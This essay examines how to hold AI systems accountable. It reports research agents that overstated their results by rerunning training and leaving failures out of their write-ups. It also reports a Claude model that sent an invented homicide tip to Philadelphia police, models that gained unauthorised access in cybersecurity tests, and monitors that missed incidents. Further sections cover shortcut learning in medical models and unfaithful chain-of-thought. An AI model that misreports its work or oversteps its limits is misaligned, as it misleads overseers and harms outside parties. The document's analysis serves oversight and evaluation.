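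## Can the same check be applied to AI agents?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, such as running code, sending email or filling in web forms. A hospital can score a sepsis warning because the warning is a prediction. An agent that spends an hour tidying a customer database may log thousands of actions without predicting anything. But its log usually contains statements about the work, which people can compare with what happened.

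### Claims that a task is done

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay 40 invoices, and the agent reports that it has paid them all. The bank statement shows 39 payments, two of them for the same invoice, so two invoices are still unpaid. The company needs the bank statement to find this out, because the agent's own notes may contain the same mistake. It should also compare copies of its records from before and after the task, because a check of the payments alone would miss other changes the agent might have made, such as to a supplier's address.

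The company can score these claims over many tasks, much as a hospital scores alerts. If the agent reports 200 tasks as done and 170 of them really are, the PPV of "done" is 85%. The company should also count the tasks the agent gave up on, because otherwise an agent that finishes only easy tasks will look the most reliable.

The company can also get a forecast by asking the agent, before each task, how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the agent answers 90% for 120 tasks and completes 84 of them (70%) correctly. It is overconfident, and a manager who relied on the 90% would check too little of its work. An agent can fake calibration more easily than a weather forecaster can, because it influences the outcome. If it gave a task a 10% chance, it could make that forecast look accurate by barely trying.

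### Research agents that overstated their results

When AI agents do research, people can check the results they report against the experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a check by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each agent could use 3,000 hours of specialised chip time, worth thousands of dollars, but had no internet access.

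Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

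The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, and a reader who sees only that score will think the method works. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

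Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also found that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The agents described their methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, were not new, or both. A reader who checked each sentence against the log could have found them all accurate and still been misled. To catch the problem, the reader had to look in the log for what the write-up omitted, starting with the number of runs.

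Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched for the term in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several poor results. The change it presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score.

Epoch studied a handful of agents on one research problem, so the result doesn't show how often agents overstate their results. The 15% figure may also soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Epoch also had advantages that most deployers lack, including a published human result to compare with and researchers who could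 check every claim.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case," and included a claim to have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

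Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

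Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine or ten to report it.

Both organisations had a record of the tip from the first night. Anthropic had the transcript, which included the instructions and the message. The police had the message and the time it arrived, but nothing in the message identified the sender as an AI. Anthropic could have discovered the problem from its own records, since the web page gave no description of a suspect that anyone could match. But an automatic check that the agent had completed its task would probably have passed this run, because the agent had chosen a form,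 filled it in and sent it.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in one of these cases a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

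Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It thought the model had only been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, but said this view might change. The police found no sign of a breach, but said this made it no less serious that an AI system had passed off invented information as coming from someone who knew about a murder. The two accounts are compatible, since the tip did little damage only because the police system treated it as spam. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after the wrong person.

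Bot Mutiny gives the date of the discovery but not what led to it. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was already searching its records after more serious incidents. It had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and had been widening its search of old transcripts since then.

After finding the tip and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed computers with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing, though catching new kinds of behaviour is harder than blocking known cases.

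### Long tasks and unclear outcomes

A forecast is a single statement, while an agent's result may depend on hundreds of actions. If each action has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 100 actions in a task will be right only about 37% of the time. Real results may be better because agents can notice and correct some errors. But a record of the final result alone won't show where a failed task went wrong. The log must include every action and what the agent saw before taking it, as the Singapore guidance on agents recommends. Such logs can be very long. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

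Forecasts of rain or default also have a clear outcome, but much of the work people give to agents does not. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against a list of criteria. The two best models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in a later round, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The earlier average of 65% could mean that all the work was mediocre, or that about two-thirds was excellent and the rest useless. A deployer would want to know which, so it should keep the mark for each criterion and decide in advance which failures make the work unusable.

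An agent tested only on work with a clear right answer could build up an excellent record and still be poor at the work its users care about. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises evaluations of research agents for being limited to narrow tasks of this kind.

The Philadelphia tip shows another difficulty with outcomes, since the model arguably did not violate the letter of its instructions. A deployer could add "never submit a false statement to a public body" to the rules and check old logs against it, but nobody can list every unacceptable action in advance, so somebody has to judge some actions after seeing them.

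### When several organisations are involved

A hospital and its software vendor may each hold part of the evidence about a sepsis model. Evidence about an AI agent can be spread more widely, because the agent can affect organisations that never agreed to use it.

For example, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. The Institute had the records of the test, Anthropic knew most about the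 model, and the people and organisations affected knew what had happened to their own systems.

Splitting the work this way makes it easy for each organisation to assume that another is watching. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents in an outside evaluation targeted its site in October 2026. A practical safeguard would be to have every agent identify itself and its operator when it contacts an outside system. The Philadelphia police could then have asked Anthropic about the tip the next morning.

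### Too many transcripts to read

In September, Anthropic described how it had searched its records for cybersecurity incidents. It first used an AI agent to go through about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August, some seven months after the incident, and only when it was gathering material for METR, an outside group, to investigate.

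Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts alone, at one minute each, would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run had one transcript, a random sample would have to include about 170 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the seven. Sampling is much better for measuring common problems, such as how often an agent wrongly reports a task as done.

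Automated review is improving fast. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. But a high detection rate can still leave people with a lot to read. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain a harmful action, and a reviewing model catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 transcripts, and only about one in 100 of those contains a harmful action.

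Automated reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the agents they review. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of its incidents, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers cannot be trusted on its own. Reviewers that also examined the files behind the papers found three kinds of failure.

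### Who has to read the log

For 72 days, nobody who could act on the Philadelphia transcript read it, so nobody was held to account. The transcript was still worth keeping, because without it the tip would have remained an anonymous message in a spam folder, and nobody could have established which model sent it or under what instructions.

Even then, the first readers worked for the company that had run the test. The police could question and criticise Anthropic only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging but showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has moved towards this for its cybersecurity incidents by giving METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. This is closer to Bovens's forum than an internal review is, although METR depends on an agreement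 with the company and cannot fine it.

Reading a log also can't undo an action. Even if an employee had read the transcript the next morning, the tip would already have reached the police. Some checks therefore have to run before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

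For everything else, a deployer can decide what to read first based on the type of action the agent took. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are a small part of most agents' work, and software can pick them out without judging whether they were wrong. If Anthropic had required someone to read every form its test agents sent to a public body within a day of its being sent, it could have told the police about the tip in July.

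## Why does a good record not show that a system takes account of context?

Whether a system is context-aware depends on how its output would change if the patient's circumstances did. A hospital's log contains one prediction for each patient as that patient was, not the prediction the system would have made for the same patient with one fact altered. This is true even if the log is complete, the hospital has lodged its hashes with a regulator, and the predictions score well under a rule fixed in advance. The good result therefore doesn't show that the system takes account of each patient's circumstances, though the hospital's board may well conclude that it does.

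### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

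The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma dangerous in pneumonia patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the rule probably reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

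Caruana and colleagues analysed the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The records list 46 facts about each patient, including asthma but not admission to intensive care. An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records, and those with asthma had usually received intensive care too.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. While they all receive intensive care, the model gives them a 5% risk, 5% of them die, and its calibration is perfect. Then doctors act on the model and send 100 of these patients home, where 25 die instead of 5. The log would now show the mistake, but only after 20 additional deaths.

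A field recording intensive care would have given reviewers a useful clue but might not have settled the question. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the log has no outcomes for asthmatic patients who did not. The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

The researchers could easily have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs, but they rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns like this the networks had learned. For instance, if hospitals treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might rate pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The caution seems justified, because when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the same records, it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. They suspect that these patients,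 too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The original researchers had not noticed either pattern.

### Different systems with the same record

A model can also predict well by using what researchers call a shortcut, something that merely tends to accompany the outcome. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the source.

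DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. For one set, the positive images came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. They had relied partly on the markers that label left and right on an X-ray, because these looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the models' predictions accordingly, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

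Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' body position differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that used it would still look accurate. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. Careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast could serve as shortcuts in one open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. The first version of Epic's sepsis model may also have used a shortcut, since University of Michigan researchers suspect that its scores tracked clinicians' suspicions.

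Even models trained on the same data can work differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their results were similar on pictures from the four camera types in the training data, but varied more on a fifth type. Two models with almost identical calibration on the first four types had clearly different calibration on the fifth. They call this underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine which of many equally accurate models the training will produce.

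They found the same thing in 15 models that predict sudden kidney injury from the records of American veterans. All 15 had similar overall scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should matter little to a model that responds to the state of the kidneys, but hospitals tend to test sicker patients at unusual hours, so a model can learn from the schedule. Some models relied on the schedule far more than others. After the changes, two models that differed only in their random starting numbers reversed their decisions mostly in different cases. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day predicted just as well, so developers could remove at least some of this dependence without losing accuracy.

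An invented example shows why scoring can't separate such models. Nurses in a hospital attach a portable monitor to every patient who is breathing fast and to nobody else. System A flags patients who are breathing fast. System B flags patients who have a monitor. After the hospital has logged 1,000 patients, it runs short of monitors, and 50 patients who are breathing fast don't get one.

| | Patients | Flagged by System A | Flagged by System B |
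|---|---|---|---|
| In the log: fast breathing, monitor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In the log: normal breathing, no monitor | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in the log: fast breathing, no monitor | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both systems made the same predictions for the patients in the log, so they get the same score by any measure. Adding another million patients like these would not reveal a difference between them. But if ten of the 50 new patients fall ill, System A will have flagged all ten and System B none.

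A reviewer who has the inputs can at least find out that the log includes no patients who were breathing fast and had no monitor. This is easy to check because two yes-or-no facts make only four combinations. The pneumonia records contain 46 such facts, which make about 70 trillion combinations. Most of them don't matter, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which ones to look for.

Comparing several models on the same cases can narrow down which predictions to check. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance often gave conflicting predictions for the same patient, though less often when the models had higher capacity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that developers of high-risk systems look for equally accurate models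 and tell deployers where the predictions conflict. A doctor could then be more cautious about a prediction if an equally good model predicts the opposite. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since they may all have learned the same asthma rule.

### What recent models rely on

Today's general-purpose models can still give right answers for the wrong reasons, though they are far more capable than the X-ray classifiers of 2020. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of nine commercial models that answer questions about images. The models answered correctly for 83% to 89% of images that showed a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour. The researchers then used software to erase the lesion and fill the gap with plausible tissue. The models still reported a finding in 41% to 62% of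 the edited images.

None of the models reported a finding when the researchers showed them a plain grey image, so they were not answering yes to every question. Something in the medical images must have prompted the answer. In some cases it was probably what remained of the lesion, because specialists who examined 36 of the erased images still saw the finding in 16. But on the other 20, which the specialists accepted as erased, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time (margin of error 32% to 56%).

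Two of Google's models in this test, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, closely resemble Systems A and B. Both were right about 87% of the images with a lesion, but Argon reported a finding in 41% of the erased images and Flash in 62%. A hospital that logged only their answers about patients with lesions would have rated them equal.

Some tests that ask models about medical images barely require the images. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 configurations of open models multiple-choice questions about medical images. The models averaged 63% with the image, 54% without it, and 30% with only the answer choices. One clue was that the right answer was often the longest. When the researchers edited 306 such questions to remove the difference in length, accuracy fell by nearly 7 points.

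Wang and colleagues point out that these results don't mean the models ignore images, and a written case history can be a good reason for a diagnosis. Models also differ. When researchers substituted the images in 60 Italian medical cases in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), one of four models lost 28 points of accuracy and another lost only 2.

The problem extends beyond images. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models reached correct answers to hard science problems. Depending on the model, 8% to 44% of correct answers came from a guess, a trial-and-error search or a half-remembered formula instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. These shares are rough, because the AI judges that sorted the solutions agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time. The experts also put 35% of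 300 sampled solutions in this category, though the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with suspicious cases.

### Rare cases inside a good average

Suppose a system is right in 99% of 10,000 cases, and a particular group makes up 1% of the cases. The system made 100 errors and the group has 100 members, so the system could have been wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else.

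More generally, a group's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the cases. With 99% accuracy overall, a group that makes up 5% of cases could have an error rate as high as 20%, while a group that makes up half of cases could have one no higher than 2%. High overall accuracy therefore limits the error rate of large groups much more than that of small ones.

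Scoring each group separately would help, but the deployer can do this only if the log records each person's group. Small groups also provide little evidence. A log of 1,000 cases would contain about ten from a group that makes up 1% of cases. Even if the system was right about all ten, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested this with unusual anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined into one. If this were the only exception, a system that always answered "two kidneys" would be right for about 99.8% of people without looking at any scans. A log of 1,000 patients would include two people with the condition on average, and would have a 14% chance of including none.

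Twenty-five models answered simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare anatomy. Their average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. When the two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Three medical students scored 91% on the typical images and 83% on the rare ones, so the rare images were not much harder to read. If 1% of a hospital's patients had rare anatomy, the models' overall accuracy would be 70.6%, too close to 71% for anyone to notice.

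The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But within one family of models, size made little difference. The smallest model was 25% accurate on rare anatomy and the largest 26%. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, but a large gap remained.

### Looking inside the system

Since correct answers can come from bad methods, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a model by the reasoning it writes down. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and a deployer can store that text in the log. A reviewer might hope to learn from the text which circumstances the model took into account.

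Anthropic tested in 2025 whether such reasoning can be trusted in this way. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that somebody favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what changed the answer.

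Somebody else's opinion is usually irrelevant, so a system that takes account of context would not change its answer because of it. These models changed theirs, and a reviewer who read their reasoning would often have thought they had relied only on the facts of the question.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models and got better but uneven results, with individual models acknowledging the hints between 40% and 90% of the time. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers, so a deployer that logs the answer and discards the reasoning would lose most of them. The figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

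Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. Models designed to reason at length did better but were not fully reliable. Written reasoning can still help people catch problems, as other researchers whom Young cites have argued. An improper reason in the text is worth investigating, but finding only proper reasons is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

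Access to the code and the training data may not help either. D'Amour and colleagues' ten retina models shared both, so an inspector could not have used them to tell which models would do badly on the fifth camera. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose could show a hospital who approved a sepsis model without showing why the model gave a particular patient a low score.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford observe that people sometimes treat being able to see a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, and ask whether anyone can open a "black box" and whether that would be enough. The retina models illustrate how people can see a system without knowing how it works. Even knowing how a system works is not the same as being able to govern it, and Bovens's forum is supposed to fill that gap.

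The asthma case is a partial counterexample, because inspecting the system did prevent harm. But the inspection worked because the rule was short enough to read and the doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. They explained the rule from their own experience of hospital care. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood test, they might have accepted it as a discovery.

### When a good record is enough

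A long record is still evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. D'Amour and colleagues accept that a test on new cases of the same kind supports a claim about a model's average performance on future cases of that kind. If the cases also vary widely, fewer shortcuts can explain the success. If the hospital's log had included even the 50 patients with fast breathing and no monitor, those entries would have exposed System B and been more useful evidence than a million of the usual ones.

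AI weather models have perhaps the most varied record of any AI systems, covering every season and climate and almost every kind of weather. But even that record gave no warning of the "rain pox" in ECMWF's AI model, because it didn't include the change in the soil moisture data.

Some evidence also suggests that good answers and good methods go together more often in stronger models. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026), two mid-sized models gave right answers without valid reasoning at average rates of 26% and 28%, while advanced models were much more consistent. A more capable model's good record may therefore deserve more trust. That extra trust should be limited, because the models in the erased-lesion test were among the strongest available.

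For some purposes, the method doesn't matter. In one problem from Ren and colleagues' study, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tried the primes in that range and found the right six. The researchers counted this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the six numbers, and no other set of primes has the same product, so the shortcut is good enough for a user who only wants the primes.

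Few predictions can be confirmed before anyone acts on them. When they can't be, a good record is enough to rely on them if future cases will resemble the logged ones, people will treat cases as they did before, and the user cares more about the total than about any individual. A bank estimating how much to set aside for bad loans is in this position. If its model overestimates the risk for some borrowers and underestimates it for others, the errors may cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects.

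A hospital could safely have used the pneumonia networks to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients would die the next winter, as long as it kept treating them as it always had. Correcting the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die might even have made the forecast worse. The rule would have led to deaths only if the hospital had used it to decide who should get care, since that care was the reason patients with asthma died less often.

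## What evidence would show that a system takes account of context?

A hospital can test whether a system takes account of context by copying a case, changing one fact and running the system on both versions. The output should change in the right direction if the fact is relevant and stay the same if it isn't.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) traces the two halves of this test to separate lines of research on language models. Behavioural testing checks that a model's answer stays the same when it should, while "contrast sets" make small changes to the input that should change the answer. A system can do well on one half and badly on the other.

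### Deciding what should matter

Before anyone alters a case, people who know the work have to list the circumstances that should affect the output and those that should not. In a hospital, they would include doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A bank would need its loan officers, and also a lawyer, because the law may forbid the bank to use a fact that helps predict default.

Any list of the facts that should affect a system's output has to be specific to that output. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase to an emergency case, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. Neither fact makes the patient more ill, so the urgency rating should not change. But the need for an interpreter would be relevant to a system that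 predicted how long the consultation would take.

For some facts, the list should also state how much the output ought to change. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg should double the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. A system that raised the dose only to 1,600 units would still be wrong.

The list is easier to defend if it is based on written rules. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions drawn from published prescribing recommendations that depend on a stated fact about the patient, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. Experts checked the questions. Even with the rules in front of them, they at first agreed on whether a question was valid only 85% of the time, and the researchers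 dropped the questions that discussion could not settle. A hospital could likewise drop a circumstance from its list if its staff still disagree about it after discussion.

### Four versions of one patient

One of those rules concerns tramadol, a strong painkiller. Doctors should lower the dose of its fast-acting form for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 millilitres a minute. Suppose a 73-year-old with back pain writes to a clinic, and a system recommends either the usual dose or a lower one. The clinic tests two hypothetical systems on four versions of the case, varying the kidney result and the style of the patient's message.

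| Version | Kidney result | Message | Correct dose | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | Plain | Usual | Lower | Usual |
| 2 | 24 | Plain | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| 3 | 52 | Dramatic | Usual | Lower | Lower |
| 4 | 24 | Dramatic | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the kidney result, as do versions 3 and 4. A system passes one of these relevant pairs if it gets both versions right. Otherwise, the clinic counts a missed change. Versions 1 and 3 differ only in style, as do versions 2 and 4. The clinic counts a false change if the recommendation differs within one of these irrelevant pairs.

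System C recommends a lower dose for everybody, so it makes no false changes but misses both relevant ones. System D lowers the dose if kidney function is poor or the message is dramatic, so it misses one of the two relevant changes and makes one false change out of two. In a kidney clinic where 95% of patients had a result below 30, System C's log would show it was right 95% of the time, even though it ignores the kidney result.

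The clinic should report the two error rates separately, because an average would hide the difference between a system that never changes its prediction and one that changes it at random. A system that tossed a coin would get both versions right only a quarter of the time, so it would miss 75% of the relevant changes. It would also make false changes in 50% of the irrelevant pairs.

If the system produces a risk score instead of a recommendation, the clinic has to decide in advance how large a shift in the score counts. It might require a relevant change to shift the risk by at least five percentage points and an irrelevant one to shift it by less than one. It should also run each version in a separate session. *Same Facts, Different Updates* found that when models were given a medical scenario and then the same scenario with one extra sentence, their responses depended on whether they could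 still see their first answer.

### When a relevant fact changes

Hou and colleagues gave 28 models 467 questions about drug safety. Of these, 284 described a single fixed patient, and 183 came from cases in which the researchers had changed a fact that determines whether a rule applies. Every model did worse on the altered cases, and the average score was 45%, compared with 64% on the fixed ones. The models got both halves right in only 20% of the 89 linked pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48%.

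The models were better at issuing a warning than at withdrawing one. They were right 58% of the time when the changed fact made a rule apply, but only 37% of the time when it meant the rule no longer applied. For a patient with a kidney result of 52, one model correctly concluded that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose, but still chose tramadol as a general precaution about kidney problems. Of the wrong answers of this type, 86% mentioned the changed fact, so a reviewer who found it in the model's written reasoning could easily have assumed that the model had used it.

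Unnecessary warnings can do harm. If a warning leads a doctor to prescribe too little of a painkiller, the patient stays in pain, and doctors who see many needless warnings tend to start ignoring them.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for medical diagnosis, using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the key evidence, so that a different disease becomes the right answer. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly but got both cases right in only 16% of pairs. When it got the original right, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time and the correct new one about 29% of the time. In the remaining 19%, it changed its diagnosis but chose the wrong disease.

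Chen and colleagues' main measure is the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which a model fails to change its answer. This measure can make a weak model look good. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, failed less often than GPT-5 (37% against 52%) but got both answers right in only 3% of the pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right is a safer comparison.

The cases were also unusually hard. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely according to the source data, so some of the "wrong" answers on the originals were nearly as reasonable as the right ones. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96%. All the models in both studies are from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better.

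Models can also miss a fact because of where it appears in the record. *RxEval* (2026) found 137 answers in which two Gemini models had chosen a drug from the patient's own allergy list. With the list repeated at the end of the prompt, the models avoided the listed drugs in 117 of the 137 cases. Testers should therefore try the same fact in different places, including the middle of a long record.

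### When an irrelevant detail changes

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 208 patient cases about cancer and general health and altered them in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language anxious or dramatic, added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and put text in capitals or lower case. Four models then gave advice on each version.

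Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they sent the same message again. On whether the patient should manage the problem at home, altering the message changed the advice about 7 percentage points more often than repeating it did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 points, and even extra spaces added 6. Many of the changes were towards recommending less care, and some patients were told to stay at home when clinicians would have sent them for treatment.

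Asking a model the same question again may be too weak a comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, well within chance, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself show bias.

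Yang and colleagues then used two Llama models to re-examine a related set of altered patient messages, from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025). They compared each alteration with a rewording that changed a similar share of the text. The alteration had a larger effect than the rewording in only 5 of 120 statistical tests, all of which concerned dramatic language in the smaller model. They confirmed that their method could detect a real effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time.

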